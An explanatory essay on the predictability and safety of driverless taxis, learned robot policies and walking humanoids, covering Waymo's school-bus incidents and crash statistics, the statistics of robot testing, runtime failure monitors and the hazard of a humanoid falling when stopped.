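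Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, scored how much an automated car could surprise others. The scores correlated at more than 0.82 with a model trained on human preferences. But their aim was to find scenes in which road users interact, so the result doesn't establish that high scores match what drivers find surprising.

### Whether Waymo scores its own driving

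The two events in the 2023 paper involved other people's cars. The paper suggests that the measures could also be used to evaluate an automated car's driving, during development or on the road. In an interview with James (2023), Dinparastdjadid said that one of Waymo's principles is not to surprise other road users, and the new metrics would "help pave the way" to measuring this.

Waymo also has patents on the idea. *Assessing surprise for autonomous vehicles* (2022) compares what an observer would expect the car to do with what the car plans to do. *Predictability-based autonomous vehicle trajectory assessments* (Refaat, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scores how predictable a planned path is by comparing it with a set of predicted paths. The patents don't show that Waymo uses these methods, and neither the paper nor the interview reports a score for Waymo's own driving.

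Waymo uses surprise to judge how well its cars respond to other road users. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a benchmark called NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict as it develops. The model reacts sooner when evidence of a conflict builds up quickly. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, developed with TU Delft, which also chooses between braking and swerving and can slow down before a conflict begins. Both models concern what surprises the driver of the responding car, so they don't measure whether the driver behind a Waymo expected it to brake.

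*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an outside proposal, addresses that question more directly. It would score a car's motion by the share of motions expected in that situation that are at least as unlikely. A score of 0.02 would put the motion among the least expected 2 per cent. According to the proposal, scores are comparable only within one model and one type of scenario. It also considers whether sudden movements have an explanation, such as a pedestrian hidden from view. That explanation won't help a driver who, like the nurse behind the corridor robot, can't see what caused the movement.

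### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta paused on a side street next to such a bus, then turned right across the front of it and drove down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus* (2025) attributes this account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles the fleet drives.

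ConsumerAffairs, in *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, quotes Waymo as saying that the car couldn't see the lights or stop sign from its angle, and that it drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. This might explain why the car pulled out, but according to NHTSA, it also drove past the extended stop arm.

More cases emerged in Austin, where the school district said that Waymo had received 20 citations by 1 December. Waymo told CBS News that it had identified the software fault and updated its cars by 17 November (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The school police then produced a video from 1 December in which a bus flashed its lights for nearly a minute before a Waymo passed it (FOX Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, 2025). The police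 also said Waymo had refused to suspend its service while the problem remained unsolved. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to update their software. According to preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal investigator, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 before any other vehicle did. The car then sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026).

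In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026), though schools were closed for part of that time.

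The law is a behavioural bound that doesn't require predicting what anyone will do. Children crossing in front of a bus rely on every car obeying it every time. The Austin case also raises a problem of repeatability, because the car's behaviour depended on a person's answer. A different agent might have kept the car where it was, even with the same bus, road and software.

### A power cut in San Francisco

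In December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut. Stopping is a reasonable fallback when one car on a quiet street cannot handle a situation, since other drivers can go round it. But a power cut can create the same problem for many cars at once, and if they all run the same software, they may all stop. Human drivers respond to a dead traffic light in different ways, which is disorderly but makes them less likely to all get stuck at once.

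Remote help can also become a bottleneck. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars share 20 agents and that each question takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car asks one question an hour, the agents are busy a third of the time. If a power cut makes every car ask a question every two minutes, questions arrive ten times faster than the agents can answer them.

This tests whether the fallback still works when the whole fleet needs it. Testing cars one at a time wouldn't reveal a failure of this kind, however repeatable their behaviour. It may not show up in crash statistics either. The Verge Today (2026) notes that blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the data companies must report, and mentions a Waymo that reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

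### A child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This is the NTSB's preliminary account, as reported by Land Line. NHTSA also opened an inquiry.

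The case depends on how the car predicts people's movements and on what it should assume about people it can't see. At 17 miles per hour, or 7.6 metres per second, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.4 metres to stop. If a child appeared 5 metres ahead, the car would hit her at about 6.2 metres per second. At 10 miles per hour, it would stop in 3.5 metres. The distances and braking figures are invented, but they show that the car's speed before the child appears can matter more than how well it reacts.

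Anyone can foresee that a child might step out between parked cars near a school, even though nobody could forecast a particular child doing so. But a car that allowed for a child in every gap would crawl past parked cars, just as the hospital robot would creep past doorways. A standard can list hidden pedestrians as a hazard for developers to consider, but someone still has to decide how much the car should slow for them and whether it should go slower outside a school.

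A human benchmark that starts at 17 miles per hour, at the moment the child appears, covers only the driver's reaction. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly. Waymo says that ReD can represent such anticipation, so it could be a better benchmark than a model of response times alone.

### How often the cars crash

Waymo reports far fewer crashes across all its driverless miles than it would expect from human drivers. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in a July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

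| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| All crashes a person would report to police | Not a headline measure | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not a headline measure |
| Human drivers used for comparison | Same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Same urban areas and years |

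It is difficult to compare Waymo fairly with human drivers because Waymo has to report minor collisions that most people would never report to the police. Waymo's main figures focus on injuries and airbag deployments, and the injury comparison raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They accepted a judgement when two of the three researchers agreed, and discussed the remaining cases. This left only 64 driverless Waymo crashes for the main comparison.

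The results for individual cities are uncertain because the numbers are small. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. In Waymo's own figures, the rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 90 per cent lower. The studies cover different years and types of crash. Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive probably also contributes to the gap, because denser areas have more crashes.

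Both comparisons leave out motorways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. Waymo (2026) reported that human drivers have far more fatal crashes late at night and at weekends, and described new benchmarks that account for the hour. Such an adjustment could make the taxis look more or less safe relative to human drivers, depending on when the taxis are busiest.

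Two quite different methods found about four-fifths fewer injury crashes, which is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than average human driving where they operate. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It is the right comparison for deciding whether the cars have reduced injuries on today's roads, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

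### What rear-end collisions reveal

If other drivers misjudge a Waymo, they might run into the back of it. Suppose a taxi is travelling at 15 metres per second and a person is driving 15 metres behind at the same speed. The taxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared for something she can't see. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, she hits it at about 11 metres per second. If the taxi brakes half as hard and she brakes as before, she never gets closer than 6 metres.

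Rear-end collisions between vehicles make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo had 88 of them, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected from the benchmark. This is the smallest significant reduction for any type of injury crash; for collisions at intersections, the reduction was 96 per cent.

But we would expect this even if nobody misjudged the taxis. A car that drives carefully can nearly eliminate the crashes it would have caused, while distracted drivers still hit it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars.

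If Waymos were much harder to anticipate than other cars, drivers would probably hit them from behind more often. They are hit less often, which is evidence against a large problem, though the rate is based on a small number of crashes and depends on how often the cars stop in traffic. There could still be a problem in particular situations, such as when a Waymo brakes for a hidden pedestrian. To find one, researchers would need to compare what happens when Waymos and human drivers brake equally hard in similar traffic, and count near-misses as well as crashes.

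### Whether the cars should drive more assertively

A taxi that merges only into gaps nobody could object to may wait a long time. Suppose a taxi has to join a lane in which everyone travels at 15 metres per second and leaves 18 metres to the car ahead. If the taxi is 4.5 metres long and must have the 25.7 metres from the earlier example both in front and behind, it needs a space of about 56 metres, which it will seldom find unless another driver makes room.

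Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider overcautious driving flawed because it blocks traffic and confuses people. They hold that a careful car may sometimes affect how others move. A taxi that edges towards the lane makes its intention clear and gives the driver behind a chance to slow down. A taxi that always backs off gives people a reason to push in, as did the robots that yielded to everyone in a crowd.

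Human-like driving should also be easier to anticipate, since most people's expectations come from human drivers. But a car that copied common bad habits would also score well on the surprise measures. The NTSB found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the stopped bus in the January incident in Austin. A network trained on traffic like that might rate a car that broke the law as less surprising than one that waited.

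Assertive driving works only if the other driver gives way, and people may read the same manoeuvre differently. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants found other vehicles assertive, aggressive or hard to read, even without clear information about which were automated. One said the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Some kept further away or waited for the other vehicle to act. A taxi that pushes forward and then hesitates could therefore be harder to deal with than one that does either consistently.

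*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. A level of assertiveness that seems normal in one city could seem rude in another, and visitors will bring expectations from home. The case for assertiveness is strongest in slow traffic, where a misunderstanding is likely to result in a dented bumper. It is much weaker near a school, where the person who has to give way may be a child who cannot see the car.

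The existing safety record can't settle the argument, because a software update that made the cars more assertive could change how people respond to them and make regular road users' expectations outdated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that even a small change to the planning software would, in principle, require collecting the statistical evidence again.

The effect would take a long time to show up in crash counts. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet drove about 50 million more by the end of June. At the past rate, about 16 front-to-rear injury crashes would be expected over that distance. If a more assertive version raised that number by a quarter, the four or so extra crashes could easily be due to chance. Comparing surprise scores from the same junctions before and after the update might reveal a change within days, but only if researchers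 had first checked the scores against what drivers there expected.

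## General-purpose robots run by learned policies

A general-purpose robot is supposed to do whatever its user asks, such as putting a red mug in the sink or finding the salad dressing, whereas a driverless taxi does one job on roads whose rules its engineers know in advance. Developers can't program every such request separately, so many now use a *vision-language-action policy* (VLA), a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. One widely tested VLA, π0.5, contains about four billion learned numbers. No engineer can work out what the robot will do by reading them, so most of what anyone knows about its behaviour comes from testing it.

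### From random noise to a movement

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual design:

1. Encoders convert the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint angles, into lists of numbers called tokens.
2. A vision-language model processes the image and instruction tokens together, which links "red mug" to the right part of the picture.
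3. A second network, the *action expert*, uses the result and the robot's state to produce an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements.

In many of these policies, the action expert starts from random noise. During training, the software takes a demonstrated sequence of movements *a* and mixes it with noise ε:

noisy sequence = α*a* + (1 − α)ε

The network receives the noisy sequence, the scene and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference ε − *a*. In use, the robot draws pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps until a plausible movement remains. It carries out some or all of that movement, takes new pictures and starts again.

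The noise lets the policy represent conflicting demonstrations. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and a mug, and half the demonstrators went left around it and half went right. The average of their movements would knock the vase over. For simplicity, suppose one number describes the whole movement, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and the noise follows a standard bell curve. A perfectly trained policy of this kind turns every negative noise value into −1 and every positive one into +1, so in the same scene it goes left half the time and right half the time.

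### What a fixed seed repeats

An engineer can remove this variation by fixing the *random seed*, the number from which the software generates its noise. The same images, instruction and joint angles then produce the same movement.

But the gripper's movement still depends on the scene as well as the noise. Suppose the noise value is fixed at 0.3, which sends the gripper right. Then someone switches on a lamp, and the new image resembles demonstrations in which 70 per cent of people went left. The policy now moves the gripper left for every noise value below about 0.52, because 70 per cent of values lie below that point. The gripper therefore goes left, even though the seed is the same. Moving the mug or rewording the instruction could have the same effect.

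A fixed seed is therefore useful for finding faults and for comparing policies in a simulator that can recreate a scene exactly. It gives a household very little assurance about how the robot will behave, because daylight and the position of the mug change all the time.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the noise alone affects test results. They had GR00T-N1.5, a policy for humanoid robots, move objects from a cabinet to a counter in five simulated kitchen scenes. They kept the scenes the same, let the noise vary and repeated the whole test ten times.

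| Version of the policy | Lowest and highest success rate, 50 runs per test | Lowest and highest success rate, 500 runs per test |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 rounds of training | 34% and 42% | 37.0% and 39.6% |
| After 80 rounds of training | 12% and 28% | 19.6% and 22.6% |

Even with 500 runs, the success rate varied by 2 to 3 points when only the noise changed. With 50 runs, a developer could easily mistake a lucky test for a better policy.

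The variation is also smaller than we would expect if every run had the same chance of success. At a success rate of 38 per cent, the standard deviation between 500-run tests would be about 2.2 points, but it was 0.8. A likely explanation is that the policy succeeded nearly every time in some scenes and hardly ever in others. If it always succeeded in two of the five scenes and never in the other three, every test would give exactly 40 per cent, but the robot would be useless to a family whose kitchen resembled one of those three.

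### What a success rate can support

Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher correctly in 18 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent, so the results are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent.

Rare harm is even harder to rule out. A robot that does something harmful in 1 per cent of jobs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent trials without a harmful event. A clean record over 300 trials is therefore compatible with a rate near 1 per cent, at which a robot doing 50 jobs a day would cause harm every other day on average. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials.

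Both calculations hold only for the conditions the trials sampled. They also assume independent trials, but 300 runs with one mug on one table are closer to one independent test of how the robot performs in a kitchen than to 300.

Reporting only the best of several results overstates a policy's success rate. Yang and colleagues saved 15 versions of each policy during training and reported the highest success rate among them. If 15 versions each had a true success rate of 70 per cent and went through 75 independent trials, the best would score about 79 per cent on average. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove this bias.

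When two policies face the same trials, only the trials in which one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose policy A alone succeeds in 10 trials and policy B alone in 15. A fair coin flipped 25 times would produce a split at least this uneven about 42 per cent of the time, so B's five extra successes are weak evidence that it is better.

Yang and colleagues found a difference of this size on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to pick up a bottle, ball or box and put it back on the table. The standard policy completed 20 of 90 trials, and a version with added depth information completed 25 (*p* = 0.51). But the version with depth information reached and touched the object in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent for the standard policy, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. The results for each stage therefore showed an improvement in reaching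 that was not clear from the overall success rates.

### Six disturbances at once

Robustness tests usually change one thing at a time. In a home, the light may be dim, the camera may have been knocked and the request may be worded unusually, all at once. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six policies in simulation under such combinations.

They varied the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording of the instruction, but not its meaning. They used 40 tasks with ten starting states each, giving 400 arrangements. At each of three levels of severity, they tested every arrangement once with each disturbance alone and once with all six together at the same settings.

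Their summary measure is

*I* = share that succeeded with all disturbances together − share that succeeded in all six separate tests

A negative value means that combining the disturbances caused more failures than appeared in the separate tests. For π0.5 at the middle severity, the first estimate was −7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −13.5 to −0.5. When the researchers repeated the whole test with a different random seed, the estimate was −3 points.

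| π0.5, middle severity, 400 arrangements | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every separate test, failed the combined one | 81 | 74 |
| Failed at least one separate test, passed the combined one | 53 | 62 |
| *I* | −7 points | −3 points |

In both tests, the combined result differed from the separate ones for about a third of the arrangements. A small value of *I* would not show this, because the two kinds of change largely cancel out when *I* is calculated.

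Luck probably accounts for part of this, because an arrangement has to succeed six times to pass all the separate tests but only once to pass the combined one. If a policy succeeded at random in 95 per cent of runs under any disturbance or combination of them, it would pass all six separate tests only 74 per cent of the time, and *I* would be about +21 points. The negative estimates for π0.5 may therefore understate the harm from combining disturbances.

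OpenVLA-OFT always produces the same chunk from the same input, so sampling noise can't explain its results. At the middle severity, 13.5 per cent of its arrangements passed the separate tests and failed the combined one, and 13.75 per cent did the reverse. The outcome therefore changed for more than a quarter of the arrangements, although *I* was almost zero. A policy's response to a new situation can be hard to predict even when the policy has no randomness.

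A policy can also cope well with one kind of change and almost always fail under another. UniVLA succeeded in 88.8 per cent of runs under the strongest changes in lighting but in only 3.8 per cent under the strongest changes in camera position. An owner who had seen the robot work by day and by lamplight might reasonably think it robust, even though it could fail if the camera were moved.

All these tests used one simulated arm. Each applied either one disturbance or all six together, so the results can't show which combinations cause the problems.

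### Fetching the usual object instead of the requested one

Rewording a request is a mild test, because the robot can still succeed by doing what it usually does in that scene. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach.

In simulation, all four policies tested went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. Two of the policies also ran on real robots, with similar results.

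| Real robot | Went for the original object | Went for the requested object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% |

π0.5 succeeded in 98.2 per cent of the simulated object tasks when given the usual instructions. That score is not evidence that the policy was following the instructions, because many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with one task, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene.

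The policies took some account of language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original object tasks fell to 64.9 per cent. On another group of tasks, it fell from 98 to 11.7 per cent, perhaps because there were fewer clues to the task in the scene. The researchers could also recover the name of the requested object from the policy's internal signals with high accuracy, but this information had little influence on which object the robot picked up.

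In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) changed the objects' positions instead. They trained SmolVLA, a small policy, to pick up one of five objects on a simulated table. In one experiment, they kept each object in its own small region during both training and testing, and compared the results with those from placing objects anywhere on the table in both. In another, they let each object appear in three of five regions during training, then tested the policy with the object in the other two.

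| Where the objects were | Picked up the requested object | Picked up any object |
|---|---|---|
| Each within its own region of 4 by 6 cm | 90% | 98% |
| Anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 cm | 2% | 12% |
| In regions where the policy had seen them | 44% | 57% |
| In regions where it had seen only other objects | 0% | 31% |

The fall to 2 per cent occurred even with 100,000 demonstrations. The larger π0.5 reached only 6 per cent with fully random placement. These results come from simulations of a single arm, with 100 runs per result, and a policy trained on more varied scenes might do much better. But in the last experiment, SmolVLA had learned every object and every region and still could not handle a new pairing of object and region.

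In most failures, the arm reached towards a seemingly arbitrary place in a smooth motion that looked confident. In the formulas for legible motion, a direct reach counts as evidence of the intended goal, so a watcher would assume that the arm had found the object when it was heading for an empty part of the table.

A policy that keeps fetching the usual object regardless of the request is highly repeatable, and the robot's owner will soon learn to predict it. The robot can still do the wrong thing, such as bringing orange juice every morning to a patient who asks for water.

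### Monitors that watch the policy

A runtime monitor is meant to detect failures while the robot is working, so that the robot can pause or call for help. One such monitor, STAC, compares the policy's successive plans. Agia and his colleagues first published it in 2024, and he describes it in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

The robot plans again before it finishes each action chunk, so successive chunks overlap in time. At each planning step, STAC samples many possible chunks and measures how much they differ from the previous step's samples over the period both cover. It adds up these differences from the start of the job and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

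Comparing whole collections of movements avoids a false alarm in the vase example. A sound policy might draw a movement to the left and then one to the right, but the mix of possible movements would stay the same. The mix would change sharply if the policy switched from planning only leftward movements to planning only rightward ones, perhaps with the gripper already beside the vase.

STAC can't detect consistent mistakes. In simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, it detected only 44 per cent of failures. Agia therefore adds a second monitor, a general vision-language model that uses a description of the task and video of the robot to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected 93 per cent of those failures. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is far too slow to prevent a collision.

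*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) samples ten possible chunks at each step and uses a trained scorer to predict how far each one departs from what a human demonstrator would have done. The robot carries out the chunk with the smallest predicted departure. In 300 simulated trials, this raised the success rate of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, from 56 to 73 per cent. Choosing one of the ten at random gave 57 per cent, so the gain came from the scoring.

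The scorer uses conformal calibration, so it can bound the departure of a single sampled chunk with a stated probability. The bound doesn't apply to the chunk the robot chooses, because the lowest of ten scores tends to be an underestimate. The scorer can also reject a good movement that no demonstrator used. If all ten chunks would move the robot toward the wrong object, choosing the best of them doesn't help.

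A separate part of *SentryVLA* monitors the internal values of the policy's network just before it produces a movement. It measures how far these values are from their usual range in successful runs and pauses the robot if the distance is too large.

| Monitor | Test | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Real robot pushing a chair | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Video model | Same runs | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
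| STAC and video model | Same runs | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| *SentryVLA*'s state monitor | Simulated object tasks | 156 of 259 | 3 of 341 |

The chair test had so few runs that its results are only a rough guide. STAC's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent, and its false-alarm rate from about 2 to 40 per cent. Its calibration used only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11. The robot in that test used a policy trained for a single task, so STAC might perform differently on a VLA.

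*SentryVLA*'s state monitor seldom raised a false alarm, but it missed 40 per cent of failures. Its performance also depended heavily on the task. Given one failed and one successful run of the same object task, it scored the failed run as more unusual about 98 per cent of the time. On tasks that tested spatial relations, it did so about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

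Lyu and colleagues also tested the monitor on a real arm by placing an object beyond its reach. Without the monitor, the arm extended towards its limits until its built-in safety system stopped it in all 20 trials. With the monitor, it paused earlier in 16 of them. The earlier pauses are useful, but an unreachable object puts the arm in an obviously unusual position. An arm that fetches juice instead of water may be in a familiar state, so neither the state monitor nor STAC would be likely to flag the mistake. The video model is the most likely to catch it, because it receives the instruction separately and can compare it with what the robot does.

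Frequent false alarms might lead an owner to start ignoring a monitor. Suppose a robot fails in 5 per cent of its jobs, and its monitor catches 80 per cent of the failures but also flags 10 per cent of the successes. In 1,000 jobs, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. An owner who checked the robot at every alarm would find nothing wrong about 70 per cent of the time.

### Treating the policy as a source of proposals

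A monitor that misses 40 per cent of failures can't reliably enforce a strict limit on where the robot may go or how hard it may push. In *SentryVLA*, drawing ten chunks also increases the time for each decision from 121 to 231 milliseconds, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 46 centimetres in the longer time. Protecting people from contact needs a faster check that does not rely on the policy.

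A safety shield like the factory arm's could do this by checking each chunk the VLA outputs. The check doesn't depend on how the policy produced the movement, so the bound holds even if the policy is random, badly trained or makes an error because of a lamp.

The bound also holds after an update to the policy, as long as the shield, the sensors and the robot's brakes stay the same. Evidence that a monitor works is less likely to hold, because an update changes the internal states and plans that engineers used to calibrate the monitor.

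The design has two main drawbacks. An interrupted movement can leave the arm in a position absent from the demonstrations, and the policy may then fail at a job it would otherwise have finished. Training the policy with the shield in place should help, as it did for the simulated factory arm. The design also assumes that the robot can stop safely, which is harder for a machine that has to balance.

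A shield that checks only for contact won't stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine. Preventing that requires a check on the object itself. For example, a separate program could read the label on the medicine in the gripper and compare it with the request before the robot lets go. Such checks are feasible for a short list of dangerous mistakes, but nobody could write one for everything that might go wrong in a kitchen.

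### What a buyer would need to know

Yang and colleagues describe VLAs as moving steadily from laboratories into industrial use. Agia wrote more cautiously in March 2026 that even the most capable of these policies cover only a small fraction of the behaviour that general-purpose use requires and are far less reliable than humans. The test results support his caution, since the humanoid that completed 20 of 90 trials only had to pick up one object at a time from an otherwise empty table.

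A robot's record in a home or factory is better evidence than a laboratory test, but only if we know when the policy was controlling it and when a person was. Suppose a household robot completes 868 of 1,000 jobs. If remote operators did 600 of them with 98 per cent success, the policy succeeded in only 70 per cent of the other 400. The policy might have done worse on the operators' 600 jobs, since operators would probably take over the harder ones.

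An owner who has spent a month watching a skilled operator load the dishwasher remotely through the robot knows little about how the policy will do it. The robot may behave differently from one operator to the next, just as the driverless taxi in Austin depended on one agent's answer about a school bus. A company that reports how well its robots do in homes should therefore state what share of the work people did remotely and report the policy's results separately.

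Even for a robot that works entirely on its own, "90 per cent successful" could mean several things. The robot might fail at one job in ten at random, in which case somebody has to check every result. It might do nine kinds of job perfectly and always fail at a tenth, which the owner can stop asking for. Or it might work in nine homes out of ten.

The rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that stops and asks for help when it can't find the mug scores the same as one that drops the mug on a child's foot. A buyer would need to know how the robot failed, how often its failures caused harm and whether it noticed them. It would also help to know how many homes the test covered and whether anyone chose the published result from several attempts.

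Buyers can test whether a robot has merely learned what usually happens at a particular table. They could put five familiar objects on the table, ask for each in turn, then swap the objects' places and ask again. A robot with this weakness will start bringing the wrong object within a few minutes.

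## A humanoid that falls when its power is cut

A safety shield can protect people from a learned policy only if the robot always has a safe way to stop. Most factory machines have one, because an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the machine still. A two-legged robot must keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. In a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

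Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has faced this problem through several generations of Digit, a two-legged robot that moves boxes in warehouses and factories. In September 2026 the company introduced Digit 5, the first version meant to work near people without a barrier.

### How a safety device made Digit fall

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company's third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop to protect people. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over if the controller lost contact with it.

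Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the controller's safety functions meet performance level d, the level that Thumm and colleagues aimed for with their calibrated arm.

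A walking robot can't freeze in mid-stride. In the simplest model, its whole weight sits at a height *h* and moves forward at speed *v*. To stop in one step, the robot has to put its foot a distance *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of its weight, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With invented figures of 1 metre per second for *v* and 0.9 metres for *h*, that distance is about 30 centimetres. If a box or somebody's foot is there, the robot has to find another place to step.

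A controlled stop also needs a charged battery, working motors and software that can still balance the robot, and one of these may have failed. A robot arm's brakes can clamp shut without power, but a humanoid has no equally simple way to stay on its feet. Agility concluded that the category 1 stop was not enough to guarantee people's safety and kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

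### How hard a toppling robot lands

A rigid, uniform rod gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose a rod of length *L* and mass *m* topples from upright with its foot fixed in place. Its centre drops by *L*/2, and all the energy this releases goes into rotation:

*mgL*/2 = ½ × (*mL*²/3) × ω²

Here ω is the rate of rotation when the rod reaches the floor. The tip moves at ω*L*, which equals √(3*gL*). For a rod 1.75 metres tall, this is about 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. A stone dropped from the same height would land at only 5.9 metres per second. The earlier Digit was also 1.75 metres tall, according to The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* (2025).

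The tip reaches its top speed only at the floor, so the speed at which it hits someone depends on their position and height.

| Tilt of the rod | Distance of the tip from the foot | Height of the tip | Speed of the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 2.6 m/s |
| 60° | 1.5 m | 0.9 m | 5.1 m/s |
| 90° | 1.75 m | Floor | 7.2 m/s |

The tip of the falling robot would hit a standing adult's shoulder fairly slowly, but the robot's weight would then be on the adult. The tip would hit someone crouching a little further away at about twice that speed.

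The rod takes about 1.25 seconds to reach the floor from a tilt of 5 degrees. A person might have time to step aside if they were watching the robot, but would not if they had their back to it.

Unlike a rod, a real robot has knees that may fold, which shortens the fall, and joint friction that may slow it. If most of the weight were near the top, the tip would land at closer to 5.9 metres per second but with more energy. Outstretched arms extend the area the robot can hit, and it may drop whatever it is carrying.

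A heavier robot of the same height and shape falls no faster, but it releases more energy. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A uniform rod of that mass and height, falling from upright, would release about 1,150 joules, roughly the same as a 50-kilogram sack dropped from 2.3 metres.

The fall also affects how far away people need to be. The 1.19-metre protective distance for the factory arm in the earlier example applies only if the arm stays where it stops. If a stop can end in a fall, a robot as tall as Digit 5 could hit someone 1.8 metres away, even after it has stopped walking.

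### What Agility has shown and what it claims

Digit 5 looks for people with cameras and other sensors. When somebody gets too close, a separate safety controller makes the robot move around them, stop or lower itself to a seated position. The robot uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, as telling Ars Technica that the robot can take different measures "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected". In that remark, he does not specify which kind of presence leads to which response.

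The public demonstration is a promotional video in which, according to Tangermann, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it would fail, because the company chooses what to include.

Agility Robotics says that its new robot will share a space with people "at a safe distance", but its account of the design gives no distance, detection rate or time needed to sit down. These figures matter most at a corner. If sitting took two seconds and a person approached at 1.6 metres per second, the robot would have to detect her at least 3.2 metres away to finish in time. If she appeared from behind a shelf two metres away, she would reach the robot while it was still on its way down. (The sitting time and distances are invented.)

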